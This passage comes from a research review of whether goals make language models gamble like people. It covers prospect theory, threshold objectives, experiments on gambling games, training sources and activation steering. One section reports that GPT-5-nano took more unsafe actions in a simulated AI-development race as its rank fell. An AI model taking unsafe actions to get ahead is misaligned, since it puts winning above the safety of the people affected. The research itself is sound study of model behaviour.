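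Preferences this small are hard to detect in single choices, but switching points give a clearer measure. The next table shows the smallest sure amount that each agent, starting with $100, would accept instead of a 50% chance of $40. The threshold agent here breaks ties by expected value. The reference-dependent agent does not distort probabilities, and without a goal it measures gains from the $100 in hand.

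| Goal | Threshold agent | Reference-dependent agent | Expected-value maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $18.20 | $20.00 |
| $110 | $10.00 | $11.50 | $20.00 |
| $140 | $40.00 | $21.80 | $20.00 |
| $141 | $20.00 | $21.50 | $20.00 |
| $200 | $20.00 | $20.30 | $20.00 |

The most useful comparison is between goals of $140 and $141. The extra dollar puts the goal just out of reach, which halves the threshold agent's price. The reference-dependent agent's price hardly changes, because it treats a $1 miss as a small loss. Probability weighting would raise both of that agent's prices by about $2, so they would stay close together.

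### How people choose when they must reach a minimum

Researchers have given people tasks in which they are rewarded only for reaching the goal, and compared their choices with the best possible strategy. The researchers find that strategy by working backwards. They work out the better option for every total a player could have before the last choice, then use those results to do the same for the choice before it.

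*Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* gives an example in which the best option changes during a game. A player needs 14 points in total from two choices. The risky option gives 10 points with a 60% chance and otherwise 1, while the safer option gives 7 with an 80% chance and otherwise 4. Both average 6.4 points. Starting with the safer option gives a 76% chance of reaching the goal, compared with 60% for the risky one. If the first choice yields 7 points, the player should choose the safer option again. If it yields only 4, the player needs 10 more and should switch to the risky option. To an observer, the player would seem more willing to gamble after a bad result, even though the goal had not changed.

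In the experiment, 59 people played games of five choices. They chose the risky option 17% to 29% of the time when the goal was 20 or 24 points, and 75% of the time when it was 40. The higher goal may not have caused this large difference, because the options changed too. The risky option had the lower average payoff when the goal was 20 or 24, and the higher average payoff when it was 40. Someone who ignored the goal and chose the option with the higher average payoff would also have taken the risky option more often in the games with the goal of 40.

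Participants made the optimal choice 75% of the time, but a person who maximised expected value would have made it 70% of the time, so the 75% figure is weak evidence that the goal mattered. An option's advantage in reaching the goal still predicted people's choices after the researchers accounted for average payoffs, which is better evidence.

The researchers also fitted a version of prospect theory with a moving reference point, equal to the points still needed divided by the number of choices left. A player who needs 20 more points in four choices would treat 5 points as neutral. On a separate set of single choices, this model best predicted 37 of the 59 participants, while the optimal strategy and random choice each best predicted 11. In the five-choice games, however, the optimal strategy with some random error fitted slightly better after a correction for the number of adjustable parameters.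 The researchers suggest that people may plan better when they can learn from playing the game than when they are given a description of a single situation.

Marbacher, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2021), in *How Goals Erase Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, removed the difference in average payoffs and presented equivalent problems in several ways. In half of the problems, participants gathered points to reach a minimum total, and in the other half they lost points and had to avoid falling below a minimum total. The totals were either positive or negative. Each of the 100 participants saw every version.

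Gain or loss wording made no difference overall. People chose the risky option 48% to 49% of the time in every version, and they tended to choose whichever option gave the better chance of meeting the goal. This suggests that a goal can override the effect that gain or loss wording usually has on people. It does not show how, because the wording would stop mattering under either a threshold objective or a goal-based reference point.

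Participants still reached the goal in only 52% of games, while optimal play would have reached it in 63%. The model with a moving reference point best described 87 people, ordinary prospect theory best described seven, and the optimal strategy best described two. The moving-reference model has six adjustable parameters and the optimal strategy has one, but the moving-reference model still fit better after a penalty for the extra parameters.

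A model with a reference point predicted one participant's choices better than the optimal strategy did. The goal was 22 points in five choices. The risky option gave 8 points with a 40% chance and otherwise 2, and the safer one gave 5 with a 70% chance and otherwise 3. On the first choice, the two options gave almost the same chance of reaching the goal, 72% and 70%, so the optimal strategy with random error predicted the risky option about half the time. The participant took the safer option every time. The fitted model predicted the safer option 94% of the time, because with a reference point of 22/5 = 4.4 points, the risky option's bad result is a loss of 2.4 and the safer option's is a loss of only 1.4.

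This evidence favours a shifting reference point over strict optimality in people, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes use thresholds. In *The use of multiple reference points in risky decision making*, Koop and Johnson (2012) gave people choices involving a minimum requirement, their present position and a goal. Participants most often maximised their chance of reaching these points, even when that meant a lower expected value or contradicted prospect theory. People who chose this way in the long-shot example would tend to take the 5% chance. People may use both kinds of reasoning, depending on how prominent the goal is and how hard it is to work out the best plan.

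### The investment game as a pursuit of the target

A threshold objective could explain why a target made models keep playing in Lee and colleagues' investment game, since an agent that stops below its target cannot reach it.

Such an agent also has a strong reason to choose the gamble with the most variance. Suppose it starts with $100 and stakes $10 a round, with no limit on rounds, until it has at least $200 or goes broke. It reaches $200 in about 37% of games if it always chooses the 10% chance of nine times the stake, but in only about 7% if it always chooses the 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake. As in bold play, reaching the target through a few large wins exposes less money to the 10% average loss than reaching it through many small ones.

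By the earlier calculation, diminishing sensitivity favours the 10% gamble only slightly and gives no reason to keep playing. A threshold objective therefore better explains the target's two main effects, more play and more variance. The models could have produced both effects by doing what the prompt asked.

But the models did not behave much like threshold agents. Even with a target, they chose the highest-variance gamble in only about two-fifths of decisions on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never chose it. A model that always kept gambling until it had $200 or nothing would go bankrupt in more than half of its games, but Lee and colleagues observed bankruptcy in only 36%. The models may have set lower targets, stopped early or run out of rounds.

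Their bets in the slot-machine game don't look like bold play either. When the prompt included the request for a target and allowed bets of up to $70, GPT-4o-mini staked $20.80 on average, GPT-4.1-mini $26.20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash $47.90. A win adds twice the stake to the balance, so a player with $100 could reach $200 with one winning bet of $50. Smaller bets would suit a target of $120 or $140, so measuring how far the models departed from the best strategy would require knowing the target for each bet.

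The models' behavior after reaching a target is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues separately counted the games in which a model raised its target only after its balance had reached the old one. All four closed models did this more often when the prompt asked for a target. An agent with a fixed threshold would have stopped, and one with a fixed reference point should have become more cautious after reaching it. The prompt may be responsible, since it let the model set a new target as play continued. A model that follows the request literally could keep supplying targets without any preference for more money.

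The models' explanations don't show whether a missed target changes their preferences or becomes their task. In one game, Claude had $66 and wrote that it wanted to reach $100, adding "I need to gain $34 or more." That sentence could express a loss measured from the target or the first step of a plan to reach it.

### The championship game

In the championship scenario, Payne asked models to choose a play when the game was tied and when their team was 15 points behind. A threshold agent whose goal is to win should take the safe play in the tied game, because it guarantees a half-point lead, while the other plays create a lead only 50% or 25% of the time. The models strongly preferred the safe play in the tied game, as a threshold objective predicts.

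When the team is 15 points behind, the same agent has no numerical reason to gamble, because no play changes the score by more than 2 points. The models still chose the all-out offensive in most replies. An agent that follows prospect theory would have only a very weak reason to do so, as the earlier calculation showed.

The prompt's wording gave the models a better reason to choose the all-out offensive. According to the prompt, the offensive would "prevent the game from becoming unwinnable", while the safe play would only stop the opponents from extending their lead. Someone who believed those descriptions and ignored the numbers would choose the offensive to keep some chance of winning. The models may also have followed the sporting convention that a team far behind near the end should attack. That convention makes sense in a real game, where more plays would follow and an early success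 could make a comeback possible.

A revised version could distinguish these explanations. The plays would add points to the team's own score, and the prompt would describe them neutrally and state that no other play will follow. If the team is 1.5 points behind, only the all-out offensive can win, so a threshold agent should choose it. A reference-dependent agent that measures points from a level score would narrowly prefer the middle play (−2.22) to the safe play (−2.25) and the offensive (−2.28). Loss aversion makes the points beyond a level score count for less. If the team is 15 points behind, the threshold agent again has no preference. A model that still chose the offensive in almost every reply would probably be following the convention.

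### When a goal changes behaviour without a gamble

A goal can also change a model's choices when risk preferences are irrelevant, as it did in the version of Huynh and colleagues' group game with no chance of disaster. Under neutral wording, 55 of 60 players run by Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed something. That number fell to seven when the prompt included a statement that only the player's own payoff mattered, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 60 to 18. A target in a risky choice could likewise change what a model pursues without changing how it values losses.

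The effect of a shortfall is hard to study in competitive games, because a player's past choices partly determine how far behind it is. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), models played companies racing to develop AI and could take safe or unsafe actions. When given no risk persona or a cautious one, GPT-5-nano took more unsafe actions as its rank fell. Being behind may have made the model more willing to gamble, but an unsafe action may also be the best way for a trailing company to win.

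With more risk-seeking personas, the pattern reversed, and GPT-5-nano acted less safely when it was ahead. In GPT-5.4-nano, the persona determined most of the behaviour and rank added little. The researchers had not assigned ranks at random, and they think selection explains GPT-5-nano's reversal better than any effect of being in the lead. If unsafe actions help a company advance, companies that take many of them will tend to be near the front. To measure the effect of a shortfall, an experimenter therefore has to assign it rather than let it arise during play.

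### Do the two accounts differ in practice?

One could reply that the distinction matters little, because both kinds of agent gamble when a safe option is likely to leave them short of the target. In the 14-point game, an agent with the moving reference point, the 1992 parameters and no probability weighting chooses the same option as the optimal strategy in every position a player can reach by choosing well. It also switches from the safer option to the risky one after a first result of 4 points.

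The two accounts may overlap for a reason. Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014), in *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*, note that prospect theory lacks a unifying principle to explain why people have the preferences it describes. Under risk-sensitivity theory, need could be that principle. A value function that bends at the goal could then be a rule of thumb for meeting needs, much easier to apply than working backwards through every possible future. If language models learned from people who use such a rule, the models' choices might fit both accounts most of the time.

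The two accounts can also be combined. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally but also places a bonus on reaching the goal. In the long-shot choice, it should take the 5% chance of $50 over the sure $40 if the bonus is worth more than $750, because 5% of $750 equals the $37.50 it gives up on average. An agent with a small bonus is close to an expected-value maximiser, and one with a very large bonus is a threshold agent. Experimenters could therefore estimate how much a model values reaching a target instead of classifying it as one type or the other.

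Still, the difference matters in practice. A user who gives an assistant a savings target of $150 probably doesn't want it to exchange a sure $40 for a 5% chance of $50. If the assistant has a threshold objective because it misunderstood the request, the user can correct it by explaining that a near miss is almost as good as success. If the target has changed how the model values losses, that explanation might have little effect. The accounts also predict risk-taking in different situations. A threshold agent takes the most extreme risks when a long shot is the only way to succeed, and has no reason to take any once success is impossible. A reference-dependent agent resists the long shot but remains slightly willing to gamble when it can't succeed.

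### A design that could settle the question

An experiment on this dispute would offer the model a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $40. Every prompt would give the model $100 and state that no further choices will follow. The experimenter would raise the sure amount in steps of 25 cents and record when the model switches to it, first with no goal and then with randomly assigned goals of $110, $140, $141 and $200. Testing more goals on each side of $140 would show the effect of varying the shortfall among goals that the gamble can reach, and separately among goals that it can't.

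The goals that no option can reach also test whether a model follows the convention that people take desperate risks when far behind. If it does, its switching point should rise as the shortfall grows. Under diminishing sensitivity, the switching point should instead fall from about $21.50 at a goal of $141 to $20.30 at $200.

The experiment would also vary what happens when the model reaches the target:

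- The prompt gives the target and says nothing about a reward.
- The model receives a $1,000 bonus for reaching the target.
- The model keeps every dollar it earns, and reaching the target brings nothing extra.

The bonus version tests whether the model can plan for a target at all. With a goal of $140, even an expected-value maximiser should refuse any sure amount below $40 in this version. The version with no extra reward tests whether the model treated the target only as a task. If it had read the target as an instruction to reach $140 no matter what, its switching point should return to about $20, whereas if the goal had become a reference point, the switching point should stay at about $21.80.

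It would also be useful to vary whether choices are worded as gains or losses. In *Need, framing, and time constraints in risky decision making*, Diederich and Wyszynski combined gain and loss wording with three levels of a minimum score in experiments on people. They found two groups of participants with different patterns of choice, and in one experiment one group took more risk than the other. An average across all participants would have hidden this difference, so researchers should also report each model's switching points separately.

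The results would be easiest to interpret at goals of $140 and $141. If the model's switching point fell from about $40 at the first goal to $20 at the second, that would indicate a threshold objective, particularly if the fall disappeared when the prompt removed any reward for reaching the target. If both switching points were between $21 and $22, and higher than the same model's switching point without a goal, that would be evidence that the target had become a reference point. If the model switched at $20 in every version except the one with the bonus, the target would have had no effect beyond the money attached to it.

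## Training text, later training and prompts as sources of the behaviour

A model that gambles when it is short of a target may have learned to do so during pretraining, the initial training on text prediction that produces a base model. Post-training may have added or strengthened the tendency. Or the model may have no general tendency to gamble below a goal, and the wording of each prompt may produce the behaviour.

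These claims can all be true at once. A base model may have been trained on thousands of stories in which a losing team takes chances, but the stories may not affect its response to a question about money, because it may not answer the question at all. Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and suitable replies, could teach it to answer, and its answers would then reflect the stories. A prompt about a losing team might still bring out the tendency to take risks when behind more strongly than a prompt about a pension.

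The claims make different predictions about the goal effect, which is the difference between a model's choices with and without a target.

| Main source | Should change the goal effect | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Using another base model | Using other instruction data |
| Post-training | Using other instruction data, or none | Using another base model |
| Prompt | Rewording the same goal | Using another base model or other instruction data |

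### Instruction tuning and the certainty effect

Early evidence pointed to post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions on three human biases. One was the certainty effect, the tendency to favour an outcome because it is certain. The models chose between options such as these:

- a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000
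- an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain.

The $4,000 option has the higher expected value both times, but people often switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. The bias score measured how much more often a model chose the $3,000 option when it was certain, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

The score was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version tuned on instructions and 0.67 for a version also trained on human feedback. It rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral 7B. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

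However, a score near zero is hard to interpret, because a model would score zero whether it maximised expected value or chose at random. Tuning may therefore have taught the models to engage with the question rather than given them a new preference. The researchers also tested the base models by comparing the likelihoods of set answers, whereas the tuned models wrote out their choices.

The certainty effect is also weak evidence about goals. In both pairs, the chance of winning $4,000 is 0.8 times the chance of winning $3,000, so someone who weights outcomes by their true probabilities will make the same choice both times, however curved their value function is. Only distorted probabilities can produce the switch, whereas the prediction that someone below a goal will gamble depends on diminishing sensitivity.

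### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the four researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, later separated the effect of the base model from that of the instruction data in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each combination three times, with a different random seed each time. The seed affects details such as the order of the training examples.

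They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases, mostly in workplace scenarios, and represented each model by its 32 scores. If pretraining matters most, models with the same base should have similar scores. The silhouette score in the next table measures how well a grouping separates the models, where 1 means clear separation and about 0 means none.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
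|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by base model worked best and was the only one of these groupings to do significantly better than chance. When the researchers used separate scores for each scenario, the silhouette score was 0.066 for grouping by base model and 0.034 for grouping by instruction data, and both were significant. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

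The separation is weak, though, since models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models that shared a base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the training text may not explain the whole difference. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other groups had tuned, which makes size a less likely explanation.

The overall pattern hides a difference between the two biases closest to prospect theory. These are the average scores over three seeds:

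| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depended mostly on the base model. Changing the base model moved the average framing score by about 0.38, while changing the instruction data moved it by about 0.04. All six OLMo models had higher framing scores than all six T5 models. Loss aversion depended mostly on the instruction data, with a difference of about 0.24 between the datasets and 0.02 between the base models. All six models trained on Tulu-2 had higher loss aversion scores than all six trained on Flan, although the lowest Tulu-2 score was 0.02 and the highest Flan score was 0.01.

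Neither pattern appears in the versions that the models' developers tuned. The developers' OLMo, trained on Tulu-2, scored 0.35 for framing and −0.02 for loss aversion. Their T5, trained on Flan, scored 0.44 and −0.04. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tuned their own versions with a method that takes less compute, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. How developers tune a model may therefore matter as much as their choice of base model or dataset.

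Neither this experiment nor the 2023 one tested goals. The goal effect should depend mainly on the base model if it behaves like the framing effect in the 12 models, whereas the instruction data should matter more if it behaves like loss aversion. Researchers could test this by giving the same 12 models the choice between a sure $20 and a 50% chance of $40, with and without a target.

### Does post-training make models more human?

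In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict *Instructed to Bias*. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave to each participant's responses.

Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people from one generation to the next.

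Both findings can be correct, because a model can share a human bias and still predict people's choices badly. Suppose 80% of people take a sure amount. A base model that gives this choice a probability of 50% shows no preference, while a tuned model that gives it 99.9% shares the human preference. But the tuned model gives only a 0.1% probability to the choice that the other 20% of people make. On the measure that Binz and colleagues used, where lower is better, the tuned model would score 1.38 and the base model 0.69.

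Overconfidence of this kind is only part of the explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models picked the most common human response less often than the base models did. They suggest that training for correct answers overwrites human habits of reasoning. If models first learned from human text to gamble when they are below a goal, such training might weaken the tendency, most of all in reasoning models, which would fit the finding that reasoning models stay closer to expected value.

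Post-training does not have to work in that direction. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned a model to preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those levels.

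Later training can change a model's risk-taking even when it contains no investment decisions. *Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025) trained versions of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews, then had them choose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. The version trained on positive reviews chose the stock 49% of the time, compared with 36% for the version trained on negative reviews. When the training text was invented financial news, the figures were 65% and 49%. A developer could therefore make an assistant more willing to take risks just by training it to be cheerful, although Zheng did not test ordinary post-training.

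### Gains and losses in a base model

The tuned models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about what pretraining produces. Marks and Vollberg directly tested a base model, Llama 3.1 405B without post-training, on an earlier version of their rating task that used a scale from −50 to 50.

Its ratings showed strong diminishing sensitivity, with an exponent of about 0.07. At that exponent, a £10 win would be rated only 1.2 times as good as a £1 win, compared with 7.6 times at the human exponent of 0.88. The diminishing sensitivity therefore arose without post-training, although the limited rating scale may have exaggerated it.

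The base model also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. The fitted curves predict that a £5 win would get an average rating of 41 and a £5 loss −32. People who did the same kind of task rated gains and losses about equally strongly, and people usually give losses more weight when they make choices. So a model that had simply copied people's feelings or choices should not have rated gains more strongly.

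Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model may instead have copied how people write. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages, even though bad events tend to affect people more than good ones. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the model's ratings with the language in its training text.

The claim that models copy human text is too vague to predict much. A model could learn from text what people did, how they felt or which stories they chose to tell. With goals, for instance, people may write more often about teams that were behind and whose gambles worked than about the many whose gambles failed. A model that learned from those stories could be more willing to gamble than the people in them.

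If the base model's choices followed its ratings, λ would be about 0.77. This would affect choices about gambles that can end above or below the goal. With that λ, someone who has $100 and a goal of $120 would prefer a 50% chance of $40 to a sure $20, which meets the goal exactly, while a loss-averse person would take the sure $20. There is no evidence that the base model would choose this way, and ratings poorly predicted the post-trained models' choices.

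The result comes from one model, which its provider withdrew before the main experiment, and from an older prompt that did not state the 50% chance of winning. The prompt was also laid out as a conversation with an assistant, so the base model may have been imitating an assistant's answer rather than an ordinary person's.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

A model may develop a human-like value function without training on accounts of human behaviour. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations and no prose. A typical equation multiplied amounts by probabilities and added or subtracted the results, as in an expected-value calculation.

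In the main version, the numbers followed patterns from everyday life. The amounts had the same distribution as payments from British bank accounts, in which small sums are much more common than large ones. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than those in the middle, as they are in the phrases English speakers use to describe chance. Another version used evenly spread numbers.

Zhu and colleagues gave the model the expected-value calculations for each gamble and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent its input. They then fitted a regression to predict how often people chose each option from these embeddings. The model itself did not choose between gambles. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each method explained in the larger of their two sets of gambles.

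| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday numbers | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic model, everyday numbers, answers removed and signs scrambled | 61.4% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 21.0% |
| Embeddings from Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |

The high percentage does not mean that the model would choose like a person, because the regression had learned from human choices. It could also use hundreds of numbers for each problem, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. Even the version trained without answers did better than prospect theory, so knowing how to calculate was not essential. Calculation mattered more in the smaller set of gambles, where removing the answers from training reduced the figure from 65.5% to 33.8%.

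The shape of the embeddings is better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the embeddings of different amounts to one dimension, they found a curve like prospect theory's, with exponents of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses and a λ of 1.4. The curve was less human-like when the model had trained on evenly spread numbers.

A likely reason is that a model with limited capacity learns to distinguish the amounts that appear most often in training. In the everyday data, amounts between $1 and $10 are almost as common as amounts between $10 and $100, so training favours distinguishing amounts within the $9 range about as much as within the $90 range. People may have a similar curve for the same reason.

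Diminishing sensitivity could therefore come from the numbers in a model's training text rather than from the stories in it. The influence would still be human, because those numbers reflect human life.

The arithmetic model's curve is centred on zero, which also suggests a test of the goal hypothesis. A model with a goal of $200 would have to calculate that $120 is $80 short before it could compress the shortfall in the same way. If it doesn't do this calculation by itself, stating the shortfall in the prompt should produce a larger goal effect than stating only the target.

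### Text that makes people look rational

Payne's argument that models absorb risk preferences from human text assumes that the text shows how people choose under risk. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems and compared the predictions with their actual choices. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did.

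When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, as if it were a participant, the correlation was 0.90. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to human choices.

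Answering without step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily make a model's predictions more human. Without it, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value, but they also matched people less well than they did with it. The best fit for GPT-4 Turbo was a mixture that sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and articles, which may make people look more logical than they are. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a separate task, GPT-4o used someone's choices to infer what they wanted, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those made by people.

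If this is right, a model could learn from human text to choose by expected value. But post-training could also be the cause, and the researchers did not compare base models with tuned versions. The problems were also bare lists of payoffs, so the result may not extend to problems told as stories.

### How much depends on the prompt

The same trained model can behave very differently under different prompts. In Payne's experiment, the threat of losing made models gamble when they played football coaches but made the same models cautious when they made career decisions. A fixed tendency to gamble when losing cannot explain both results. In Bini and colleagues' experiment, telling a model to think like a rational investor weakened the human pattern only slightly, but Dubedy's rich and poor personas behaved very differently, partly because their goals contained advice about risk.

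Post-training affects how strongly a model responds to instructions to take or avoid risks. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-question survey of risk tolerance from personal finance, in which higher scores indicate more willingness to take risks. They used a neutral prompt, a prompt that encouraged risk and a prompt that encouraged caution.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Risk-taking prompt | Cautious prompt | Gap between the last two |
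|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |

The base and tuned models had similar scores under the neutral prompt, but the tuned models responded more to the other prompts. The difference was especially large for Llama. Much of the prompt's apparent effect may therefore depend on post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions. If models treat a target as an instruction, the goal effect should also be larger in tuned models than in their base models.

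Random answers would also give a middling score, so the similar neutral scores do not show that the base models had the same preferences. Wang, Li and Chen fitted many possible utility functions to each model's answers in a separate set of choices between lotteries. The best function correctly predicted 70% of base Llama's choices and 94% of tuned Llama's. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. Because the base models' choices were less predictable, detecting a small goal effect in them may take more repetitions.

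Details that should be irrelevant can also change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All the models were risk averse, but reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly they preferred one investment over another. These changes mostly affected the final choice when the model was nearly indifferent.

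A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two answers' logits determines the odds between them. If the difference is 0, each answer has a 50% chance. Raising the difference to 1 gives the favoured answer a 73% chance, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases that chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

A model that values money linearly would be nearly indifferent between a sure $20 and a 50% chance of $40. Almost any addition to the prompt could then change its answer, including a target that it does not treat as a reference point. Experimenters should therefore compare the target with an irrelevant sentence of similar length that also contains a number. The model's switching point is less sensitive to such additions, because a small effect of wording should move it very little.

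Another part of Zheng's experiment showed models an image before each investment decision and told them it was unrelated. The models were 17.7% more likely to choose the stock after the most positive images than after the most negative ones, although the images barely affected their estimates of how good the stock was. A target such as "become rich" might therefore raise risk-taking through its positive tone alone.

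*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared real people's survey answers with answers simulated by two ChatGPT models. The models were generally more risk averse than the people, and their risk attitudes differed between English and Chinese prompts. Training text is a plausible source of the difference between languages, because a model may learn different associations from each one. The language of the prompt would then determine which associations affect the choice.

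### Recall of published experiments

Models may also reproduce human choices because their training data describes the experiments. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason for caution about treating language models as models of human thought, since developers rarely disclose all of that data. A model could have memorised the usual answer to a famous question without having any preference of its own.

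The certainty effect in *Instructed to Bias* may have risen partly because the tuned models repeated an answer from their training text, the one most people gave in a well-known experiment. The choice between $4,000 and $3,000 comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, and Itzhak and colleagues kept their prizes between $2,400 and $5,000. A base model could have learned the same answer but be less likely to give it, because it hasn't been trained to answer questions.

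New scenarios, such as Payne's, prevent a model from recalling the answer to a particular question, but the model may still recall the general finding that people take a sure gain and gamble to avoid a sure loss. The reversal in Payne's career scenario counts against recall as the only explanation, although a model might apply the rule only when a scenario resembles the textbook examples.

Changing the amounts gives a stronger test. An experimenter could take the 1979 question about a sure $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000 and reduce the sure amount to $300 in both the gain and loss versions. With the 1992 parameters, a person would then gamble for the gain and accept the sure loss, the reverse of the famous answers. A model that had only memorised the rule would still take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, so the test can detect recall. It can't measure curvature, because an expected-value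 maximiser would make the same choices as the person.

Memorised answers are probably a smaller problem for experiments on goals, because these are less famous than Kahneman and Tversky's questions. But models' training text may include reviews such as *Goals Gone Wild*, which report that ambitious goals make people take more risk. Researchers could search for such passages in OLMo's training text, which is public. They could also train small models with and without these passages to see whether removing them eliminates the goal effect.

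## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers often can't tell from a model's choices whether a goal has changed how the model values money or has only given it a task. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also study the numbers it computes before it answers. If a goal acts as a reference point, some of those numbers should represent how far each outcome is from the goal, or what the outcome is worth relative to the goal, and changing those numbers should change the choice. Several teams have looked inside models that were taking risks, but most studied risk taking in general rather than reference points.

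### Reading a quantity and changing a choice

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. To read a quantity such as the size of the next bet, researchers look for a direction along which the activations shift as the bet grows, then check that it also tracks bet size in games they did not use to find it.

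A successful reading shows only that the information is present. A model that has just processed "your target is $200" may represent the target without using it to choose, so changing the direction from which the target can be read may not change the model's choices.

Researchers have to intervene on the model's activations to find out whether a direction affects the choice. They can add the direction, which is called steering, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it. If the direction does affect the choice, the choice should change more than it does with random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an answer. Steering in the opposite direction should have the opposite effect.

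A direction that passes these tests can still be interpreted in several ways. If it leads to larger bets, it may represent a taste for risk, a plan for reaching a target, or just a tendency to write larger numbers.

### Reading the next bet

Lee and colleagues studied the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models played the gambling games. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They used 200 of these features to predict what share of its balance the model was about to bet, after removing the part that the balance and the round number could predict. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

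In the slot-machine game, the R² for decoding the bet was 0.167 for Gemma and 0.109 for Llama. Asking the model to set a target made the bet easier to decode. Gemma's R² rose from 0.063 without that request to 0.153 with it, and Llama's rose from 0.082 to 0.113. The increase remained when Lee and colleagues compared rounds with similar balances. But the request made little difference in the investment game, where Gemma's R² went from 0.203 to 0.187.

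The features also improved on predictions made from a record of the game alone. For Gemma's slot-machine bets, adding the features to the record raised R² from 0.140 to 0.205.

The increase under a target is harder to interpret. R² depends partly on how much the bets vary, so if a target makes a model's bets more varied, R² can rise even though the activations represent them no more precisely. Lee and colleagues also looked only for the bet in the activations, not for the target or the shortfall, so a higher R² does not show that the model valued its losses differently.

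### Changing the next bet

Lee and colleagues then tested three directions. They took the first from the features that predicted the bet, and the second from activations that tracked the balance. For the third, they compared each bet with the usual bet at the same balance and round, then took the difference between the model's average activations in the boldest quarter of rounds and in the most cautious quarter. All of these rounds came from games in which the model was not asked to set a target.

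The researchers added each direction to six consecutive layers, at strengths from −3 to +3. One unit was 3% of the typical activation size at that layer. The table shows how much the average bet changed, in percentage points of the balance.

| Direction | Change per unit added, Gemma | Change after removal, Gemma | Change after removal, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own bold and cautious bets | +4.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
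| Features that predicted the bet | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Balance | +0.7 | +4.6 | −0.6 |

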